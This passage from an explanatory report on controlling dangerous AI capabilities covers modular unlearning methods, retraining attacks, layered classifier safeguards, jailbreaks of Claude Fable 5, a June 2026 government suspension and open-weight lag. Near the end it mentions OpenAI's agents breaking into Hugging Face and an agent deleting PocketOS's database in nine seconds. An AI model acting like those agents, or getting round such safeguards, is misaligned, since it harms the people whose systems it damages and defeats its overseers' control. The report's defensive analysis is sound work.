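A ratio of 0.6 doesn't mean that the model knows 60% of the subject. Loss falls quickly early in training and slowly later, so a model can be only slightly worse than the baseline and still have a ratio well below 1. The researchers fit a curve to the baseline's record:

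$$L(s) = A\,(s + s_0)^{-\alpha}$$

If α were 0.1 and s₀ were zero (both invented values), the loss after 6,000 steps would be 0.6^(−0.1), or about 1.05, times the loss after 10,000. The model with a compute ratio of 0.6 would therefore have a loss only about 5% higher than the baseline's. The compute ratio also differs from the ratio r used earlier for unlearning, which compares how much training two models need to learn a subject.

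### Forgetting a kind of story

The first experiment used about 2 million short children's stories, written by a language model and labelled with 48 topics. Four topics each had their own module: alien encounters, deadlines, bygone eras and cultural traditions. For comparison, Roland and colleagues trained five filtered models. One was trained on only the other 44 topics, and each of the rest was trained on those 44 plus a different one of the four module topics. The researchers wanted a single GRAM model with 26 million weights to imitate all five.

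The researchers also tested two methods that require less compute. In the first, a developer trains a model on the 44 general topics, freezes it, and trains a small add-on called a LoRA adapter for each remaining topic. The second, MaxEnt, is an unlearning method that makes a finished model's predictions on unwanted text as uncertain as possible. The table gives average compute ratios. For the last column, they briefly trained each model on the topics it was supposed to lack.

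| Method | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| LoRA adapters | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM came very close to filtering on every measure, while a little retraining almost completely reversed MaxEnt.

GRAM's scores on removed topics look high because removing a module takes away only what is particular to the topic. Even in one of the clearer cases, with only the alien module on, GRAM scored 0.61 on deadline stories. The corresponding filtered model scored 0.65, though it had never trained on a story labelled with that topic. Most of a deadline story consists of ordinary words and sentence patterns, which a model also learns from other topics. Roland and colleagues suspect that in small models most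 of the baseline's progress on any subject comes from this general knowledge of language.

Their sample stories fit this explanation. One prompt describes a boy called Samuel who wakes before dawn to a strange whirring noise. With the alien module on, GRAM continued the story with a small, glowing alien in his yard. With the module off, it still wrote a story, but with tiny robots working in the fields and no aliens.

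When the researchers raised the probability p from 0 to 1, the score on kept topics rose from 0.88 to 1.04, because the large core could learn from those stories too. But the score on removed topics also rose, from 0.69 to 0.89, and retraining raised it further to 0.97. A developer who wants a subject to be fully removable must therefore accept a model that is somewhat worse at that subject when its module is on.

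The core also needs to be trained with the modules both on and off. When no module ran on general text during training, turning one on lowered the general score from 0.98 to 0.87. When a module ran on every general batch, the core came to depend on having one, and its general score fell to 0.79 with all modules off.

### Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp

For a more realistic test, Roland and colleagues trained models with about 800 million weights on 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers. They added 40 million tokens from each of four special subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and code in Lisp, a language rare enough to stand in for a company's private code. The general data included other scientific papers in the same format, so a module could not score well merely by learning how papers are laid out.

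GRAM again roughly matched filtering, both on general text and on the subjects that were kept or removed. In sentences picked to illustrate the effect, turning off a module mainly made the specialised words harder to predict. In one about how a herpes virus lies dormant, the loss rose on words such as "latency" and "viral" but hardly at all on the grammar around them.

The researchers then tried to restore each removed subject by training the models on about half a million tokens of text about it, repeated up to 200 times. GRAM, filtering and the adapters all resisted this retraining much better than MaxEnt. The attack was small, using only about 1.3% as much text on each subject as the original training had included.

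LoRA adapters did about as well as GRAM until the researchers turned on several at once. The adapters then interfered with one another, while GRAM's virology score stayed the same with all four modules on. Each module can be turned on or off independently, so GRAM produces 16 versions of the model from one training run, using the same computing power as the baseline. Filtering would need a separate run for each version. GRAM does need more storage, because the four modules together have about 197 million weights, around a quarter as many as the baseline.

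The switches can also take values between 0 and 1. As the researchers turned up the virology module, its compute ratio rose steadily to about 0.98, and performance on general text didn't change. A company could use this to give some customers partial access to a subject.

### From 50 million to 5 billion weights

Roland and colleagues repeated the experiment at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights, and trained the larger models on proportionally more text. They kept virology and removed the other three subjects. As the models grew, the ratios on removed subjects fell for filtering, GRAM and adapters, while general performance stayed close to the baseline's. The researchers suggest that more of a large baseline's progress comes from specialised text, so a model that goes without this text falls further behind.

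This is encouraging, but the ratio compares each model with a baseline of its own size. Roland and colleagues note on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog that, in absolute terms, the bigger models are still better at the subjects they were meant to lose. The ratio could therefore fall from 0.7 to 0.6 even as absolute performance on those subjects improves.

The larger models also seemed harder to retrain, but this may be partly due to the test's design. The attack always used about half a million tokens per subject. That was equivalent to more than a fifth of the smallest model's training data on each subject (about 2.4 million tokens), but only 0.2% of the largest model's (about 250 million). Scaling the attack with the model would be a fairer test of whether size itself makes retraining harder.

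The results for the two largest sizes also come from one run each. At 5 billion weights, GRAM did unexpectedly well on virology, which the researchers attribute to a change in how they combined training updates.

### Selective gradient masking and missing labels

GRAM builds on *Gradient Routing* (2024), which tested the idea on a model with 0.7 billion weights. Its training method confined what the model learned from 20 virology-related tokens to a small set of weights, which the researchers then deleted. Even after brief retraining on two examples of hazardous biology text, the model's loss on such text was 0.182 higher than before the deletion, compared with an increase of 0.032 on ordinary educational text.

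Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) developed a stricter version, selective gradient masking, in *Beyond Data Filtering*. They reserve a few of the model's existing weights for one unwanted subject instead of adding modules. Text labelled with that subject can change only the reserved weights. For some of the other text, they set the reserved weights to zero so the model learns to work without them. Any remaining text trains the whole network normally. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero permanently.

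The method's main advantage is that it tolerates missing labels. In one test, Shilov and colleagues trained a model on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove the Spanish. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, without a label. After they removed the reserved weights, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model that had trained on only 965,000 Spanish tokens:

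$$\frac{965{,}000}{144{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.7\%$$

If a filter had missed the same text, the model would have learned from all of it. Labelled Spanish text seems to make the reserved weights good at Spanish early in training, and unlabelled Spanish text then mostly changes those weights too.

Roland and colleagues found a similar effect when they hid half the labels from a model with 400 million weights. With all its modules off, GRAM had a compute ratio of 0.60 on the special subjects, compared with 0.85 for filtering. In both studies the missing labels were chosen at random. Real classifiers make systematic mistakes, such as missing every document written in slang, and Roland and colleagues list the effect of such mistakes as an open question.

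Shilov and colleagues also tried to remove biology from a model with 254 million weights, trained on English Wikipedia, using selective gradient masking. They then retrained it on a mixture of biology and other articles until it predicted biology as well as an unfiltered model. This took 350 steps. A model trained without biology, medicine, chemistry and environmental articles also took 350 steps, while a model that had unlearned biology through RMU took 50. If the filtered model counts as one that never learned biology, r was about 1 for selective gradient masking and 0.14 for RMU.

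Part of this resistance may come from the model being weaker overall, since the method made training on general text about 5% less efficient. In the later stages of relearning, the model regained biology knowledge at about the same rate as a filtered model that was equally good at general text.

### Modules that belong to data owners

The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research organisation, designed a modular model for people who want to contribute data but keep the right to withdraw it. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, used a structure called a mixture of experts. Each layer has several blocks, called experts, and a small component called a router scores them for each token. Only the highest-scoring ones run:

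$$y = \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{top } k} w_i \, M_i(x)$$

M_i(x) is the output of expert i, and w_i is the weight the router assigns to it. In GRAM an operator sets the switches, but here the router chooses among the experts the operator has not removed.

The process starts with a model of 7 billion weights, trained on public text. Each data owner takes a copy, freezes it, and trains one new expert beside it on private data. The frozen model is a common reference point, so the experts work together even though they were trained separately. Each owner keeps the data and hands over the finished expert, along with a row of numbers that the router uses to score it. To withdraw, the owner has the expert and its row deleted.

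In the basic version, this leaves exactly the model the institute would have assembled if the owner had never taken part. The basic version therefore meets the standard of exact unlearning without retraining. GRAM doesn't meet that standard, because its core learns from some of the special text.

Removing an owner's data is different from removing a capability. Shi and colleagues tested seven data sets, including news, mathematics and Reddit posts, as stand-ins for real owners' data. Deleting the news expert made the model worse at writing news and had little effect on unrelated tasks. But the public model, trained without news articles, scored 76.0 on news writing, compared with 80.7 for the full model. A newspaper could therefore withdraw its contribution, but the model would still write passable news.

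Mathematics depends much more on the private data. The public model scored 8.2 on two mathematics tests, and the full model scored 48.5. Withdrawing the mathematics expert might therefore remove much of that skill, although other experts, such as the one trained on educational text, could supply some of it.

Sharing an expert also reveals a little of the data it was trained on. The researchers prompted the full model with the openings of 10,000 documents from the mathematics set, ten times each. It produced near copies of 0.7% of the documents, compared with 0.1% for the public model, which had not been trained on them. The researchers recommend that owners of sensitive data use a training method that limits such leaks.

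### A key inside the weights

A developer can get a similar effect without putting the capability in a separate part of the model. In *SudoLM*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) train a model to use its restricted knowledge only when the user supplies a secret key. In two trial applications, the method controlled access effectively and preserved the model's general usefulness.

Like the password-protected chemistry model described earlier, this method only suppresses the capability. The developer has no module to delete before giving a copy to someone without a key. The method may still appeal to a company that keeps its model on its own servers, since it needs no special architecture.

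### What does not fit into a module

With GRAM, the developer has to choose the subjects and label the text before training, so there is no module for a danger that becomes apparent later. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) proposes a way of adding a module to a finished mixture-of-experts model. The method trains new experts on hazardous text and trains the original ones on general text with the new experts turned off, which should make the hazardous knowledge in the original experts gradually decay. But it freezes the layers that all the experts share, so any hazardous knowledge in those layers would stay.

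Broad skills are harder to confine to a removable module. Claude Mythos Preview's skill at writing exploits apparently came from general progress in coding and reasoning, so a module trained on cybersecurity papers would hold the field's vocabulary and findings but probably not much of that skill. Anthropic acknowledges that some dangerous capabilities may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate them cleanly.

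The experiments provide little evidence on this because they measured how well models predict text, not what they can help someone do. Even the largest GRAM model, with 5 billion weights, was far smaller than the leading commercial models. Roland and colleagues have not yet worked out how to turn a GRAM model into an assistant that follows instructions. The training this requires could blur the separation between the core and the modules.

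As with filtering, a user can supply the missing material in the prompt. A commenter on the forum LessWrong asked whether GRAM would still be useful once models could work out the missing knowledge themselves. A reply under the post by Roland and colleagues argued that it would, because a company hosting the model can monitor the context for such material, and because feeding in millions of tokens of virology takes the attacker time and computing power. Monitoring by the host does not help once people can run the model on their own machines.

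Anthropic has not used GRAM in any of its production models and is not sure it ever will. The Allen Institute has published FlexOlmo's weights, so an owner who withdraws can't have their expert deleted from copies people have already downloaded.

A developer could avoid this problem by deleting the dangerous modules before publishing the weights. AE Studio's *GRAM momentum edition*, a newsletter from the company that developed GRAM with Anthropic, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called the method a promising way to make open-weight models safer. The developer would still need to keep a complete copy for trusted customers such as vaccine researchers. Anyone who stole that copy could turn on the virology module by changing a 0 to a 1.

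## Controlling who may use a model

A developer that keeps a complete model for trusted customers has to stop everyone else from using it. Its ability to do so bears directly on the third premise of the argument for enabled abilities, that people keep the power to withdraw access. That ability depends largely on who holds the model's weights.

### Checks on a hosted model

Customers of a hosted model send requests to the developer's servers and never get the weights. A request usually goes through several checks:

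1. The server checks that the request comes from a valid account and looks up what that account may use.
2. A classifier examines the request and can block it if it looks like misuse.
3. The model answers, or refuses because of its training.
4. A classifier examines the answer and can stop it from reaching the customer.
5. The company looks for patterns of misuse across many requests and can restrict or close an account.

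The last check requires records, so Anthropic keeps all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days.

As with the classifiers that filter training data, blocking more harmful requests means blocking more harmless ones too. In an invented example, 100 of 100,000 requests are harmful. If the classifier blocks every request it rates at least 50% likely to be harmful, it stops 90 of the harmful requests and 500 harmless ones. Lowering the threshold to 10% stops 99 harmful requests and 4,000 harmless ones. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls the extra blocking a "safety margin". With this margin, a jailbreak, which is a trick that gets a request past the classifier, may unlock only something the margin blocks, such as routine debugging. The worst kind, a universal jailbreak, unlocks a whole class of harmful requests.

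### Two products from one model

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was available to everyone, but its classifiers passed requests about cybersecurity, and most about biology and chemistry, to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model. Mythos 5 went to a small group of organisations that defend important software, and Anthropic lifted the cyber safeguards for them. Anthropic also planned a version for selected biologists, with the biology safeguards removed and the cyber safeguards left in place.

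A defender and an ordinary customer could therefore ask the same question about a software flaw and get answers from different models. According to early data, Fable 5 passed no requests to another model in more than 95% of sessions, and Anthropic describes its performance in those sessions as effectively the same as Mythos 5's.

Fable 5 made no progress on any of a set of cyberattack tasks when Anthropic ran it without trying to evade its classifiers. Yet Anthropic says Mythos 5 has the strongest cyber capabilities of any model in the world. If the two have the same weights, the difference must come from the software around them. Anthropic later wrote that Fable 5 "provides no such unique offensive capabilities". That can be true of the product while its classifiers work, but it is false of the underlying model, because the classifiers block its capabilities without removing them.

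The claim that the two products share weights comes from Anthropic, and outsiders cannot inspect the weights to check it. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) repeats the claim.

### Refusals that survive a change of tier

OpenAI's tiers are more complicated, because some of the restrictions are in the weights. In August 2026 the company described two levels of Daybreak, its programme for people who defend computer systems. Daybreak Blue removes the system-level safeguards from general models such as GPT-5.6 Sol. Daybreak Red gives access to models that OpenAI has trained further for security work. Applicants must prove their identity and make legal declarations about how they will use the models. Since September, individual members have also needed a hardware security key, a small device that proves who is logging in.

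OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often each version carried out advanced requests, such as getting around a login check:

| Version | Advanced cyber requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the outer safeguards made almost no difference on these requests, because Sol's own training still led it to refuse. OpenAI had to train a new version to change that.

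Most of the jump to 95% probably doesn't reflect a gain in skill. The completion rate mostly measures how often a model tries, in Harding and Sharadin's sense, and Sol could already do much of what it refused to do. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working exploit, Sol with Blue access did better than GPT-5.6-Cyber under the standard limit of 300 turns. The extra training did improve some specialised skills.

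GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing on 3 September, combines both kinds of restriction. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the broadly available version can review code for security problems and patch them but refuses to write a proof-of-concept exploit, code that demonstrates how to use a flaw. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that organisations in Daybreak were to get the model first, followed within days by paying ChatGPT customers and outside developers. Two days earlier, Axios had reported that the most advanced cyber features were only for a small group of testers.

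OpenAI classes Astra as "Critical" for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools and access it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. In one test on 20 recently disclosed flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, Astra also found and exploited two unreported flaws. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) notes that its published exploit scores reflect Daybreak Blue access, not the default settings. A customer with an ordinary account would see much lower scores from the same model.

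Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in OpenAI's jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for Sol. That leaves 8.5% for the classifiers to catch. If they missed one in ten of those (an invented figure), and if every attempt were independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be:

$$1 - (1 - 0.085 \times 0.1)^{100} \approx 57\%$$

Real attempts are not independent, since a prompt that gets past the model may also get past the classifier. But the calculation still shows why a company has to watch whole accounts as well as single requests. OpenAI, for example, makes Astra refuse a wider range of requests from accounts it considers risky.

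### The suspension of June 2026

Anthropic had to withdraw Fable 5 three days after releasing it. On 12 June, the US government used export-control law to order the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's advice to businesses, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls this the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model.

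The order didn't cover American users, but Anthropic cut off everyone because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

Willison (2026) ran a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. The script got its last reply just before 9:58pm Eastern time and its first error at 9:59pm, 4 hours and 38 minutes after the directive arrived. Other customers may have lost access earlier or later. The error message directed Willison to Opus 4.8, which stayed available along with Anthropic's other models.

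The government said that hostile actors might jailbreak the models. Its concern came from a report by Amazon researchers, whose prompts got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the technique as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company tested other models and reported that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws. It also reported that every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code.

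If those tests are right, the jailbreak gave an attacker nothing new, and withdrawing access to Fable 5 did little to stop anyone from getting these particular results. But Anthropic had an obvious commercial interest in that conclusion, and the government published no evidence. The tests also don't show what a broader jailbreak might have made possible. Outside testers had spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak without success, but Anthropic had acknowledged at launch that the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a short trial.

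On 26 June the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day.

Anthropic changed Fable 5's safeguards by training a new classifier that blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time, though it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. *Fable's Return and Fallout* treats the added safeguards as part of an agreement with the government. Anthropic also promised officials earlier access to powerful new models, prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks, and computing power for government testing.

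In the days after the return, some users complained that the model had become worse at coding and refused basic biology questions. Anthropic confirmed that it would send some routine coding tasks to Opus 4.8. Sending tasks to another model would make the product worse without changing the original model. In describing the changes, Anthropic mentioned a classifier but no retraining.

The episode is strong evidence for the weak form of the enabled-abilities claim, because a government ended nearly everyone's use of two leading models in an evening, over the developer's objections. It is also evidence against the strong form, because approved users regained access to Mythos 5 without the model being retrained. Its weights had stayed on Anthropic's servers throughout.

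### Copies that nobody can recall

If Fable 5 had been an open-weight model, the same directive would have achieved much less. The government could have ordered websites to stop offering the file and hosting companies to stop running it, but copies already on people's computers would have kept working. For a model as widely downloaded as Llama 3.1 70B, nobody has a list of where all the copies are.

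The other checks disappear as well, because someone who runs a model on their own machine doesn't need an account and can leave out the classifiers. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* notes that the safeguards on open models are easy to bypass because nobody controls access. Trained refusals remain in the weights, but they only suppress the model's capabilities, and further training can undo them.

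Stolen weights give the thief the same freedom, though fewer people have them and the developer may not know about the theft. A model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. The largest commercial models are probably much bigger, and a thief would need expensive chips to run one. Anyone who stole Fable 5's weights would also have Mythos 5's, because the classifiers that separate the two products are not in the file.

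A customer can also copy some of a model's capabilities without access to its weights, by training another model on its answers (distillation). Closing the customer's account stops further copying, but the new model keeps what it has learned. Anthropic reports large-scale distillation attempts, and Fable 5's classifiers redirect suspected attempts to Opus 4.8.

### How long a restriction holds

Even if a developer guards its own weights perfectly, another developer may publish a model that can do the same things. How soon this happens sets a limit on how long restricting the first model keeps the capability scarce. With C(t) for the best score of any closed model at time t and O(t) for the best score of any open one, the lag ℓ is the number that satisfies:

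$$O(t) = C(t - \ell)$$

The AI research organisation Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open models had been an average of four months behind closed ones since January. It measures this on an index that combines many test results. Kimi K2.6, an open model released in April 2026, scored 151.6, and Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier. This single comparison is weak evidence of the gap, because the uncertainty range for Kimi's score is about 148 to 159.

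Later estimates focus on cybersecurity. The AI Security Institute tested GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and put it four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for earlier open models. *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI's list of its research, gives a lag of six to seven months for the newer GLM-5.3.

| Estimate | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General capability | About 3 months |
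| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | 4 months |
| AI Security Institute, 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |

The true gap may be larger. An analysis on LessWrong, *How far behind are open models*, compared public tests with private ones and found that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. A developer can train towards a public test, even unintentionally, and if open models benefit more from this, their scores will make them look closer to closed models than they are. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2 to be probably the most cyber-capable open model at its release, but still significantly weaker than the best closed American models.

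If the lag is six to seven months, an open model would match Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, around October or November. The lag is an average over past models, and Mythos Preview was an unusually large jump, so catching up with it could take longer. Open models seem to be getting close on some tasks. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for Firefox into working exploits before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. Mythos Preview had also written exploits for Firefox flaws that Mozilla had already fixed, but the two tests were different, so the results don't show that the models are equally good.

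A half-year lag before open models catch up is still useful. If defenders use a restricted model to find and repair flaws during that time, an attacker who later gets an equally capable open model will have fewer flaws to exploit. But the repairs only help if they reach users, and a shorter lag gives defenders less time to make them.

The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the White House's voluntary reviews cover certain closed models and apparently no open ones. The article also gives a defence of openness. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used the open model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July. Nobody could have withdrawn the model during the attack, but an attacker using an open model would have the same advantage.

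### What makes withdrawal expensive

People who can withdraw a model may still decide not to. *Can't we just unplug it?*, an essay that grew out of a conversation with British officials, lists properties that make any system hard to shut down. Three of these properties already apply to ordinary AI products, even if the model does not resist.

Dependence can make a model hard to withdraw. A bank can be too big to fail because so much else relies on it, and the people its closure would hurt have a reason to oppose it. Anthropic called Fable 5 a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". Some businesses had built it into sales platforms and programming tools, and Greenberg Traurig advised them to find every place where their software might call it, including indirectly through other suppliers. Switching to another model could mean checking the new model's results and a business's own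 promises to customers again.

Withdrawing a model can also be too slow to prevent harm. Four and a half hours is quick for a company responding to a legal order, but the agent that deleted PocketOS's database took nine seconds. Only a limit already in place, such as a token with narrower permissions, would help against harm that fast.

The third factor is the number of copies. Engineers run a popular model on many machines so that no single failure can stop it. Fable 5 was also available through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so withdrawing it fully required those companies to act too. Withdrawing every copy is manageable while every operator is known and cooperates, but not when strangers run the model from downloaded files.

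Withdrawing access can also make later withdrawals harder. *Fable's Return and Fallout* argues that countries which see the US government cut off leading models have a strong reason to build their own. If they do, more governments will control powerful models, and no single order will be able to cut off access to all of them.

One reply is that companies routinely withdraw hosted services, by retiring old versions or changing what a subscription includes, and customers cope. Before the directive arrived, Anthropic had already planned to remove Fable 5 from its subscription plans on 23 June because it expected more demand than it could serve. The suspension itself went fairly smoothly, even with no notice. Anthropic apologised, customers complained, and the models were back within three weeks.

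The reply is convincing when only one product is withdrawn and a good substitute exists. Willison's error message listed a substitute, and a business that was using Fable 5 on Friday afternoon could switch to Opus 4.8 that night. Nobody has tried withdrawing every capable model at once, which would leave those businesses with no capable substitute.
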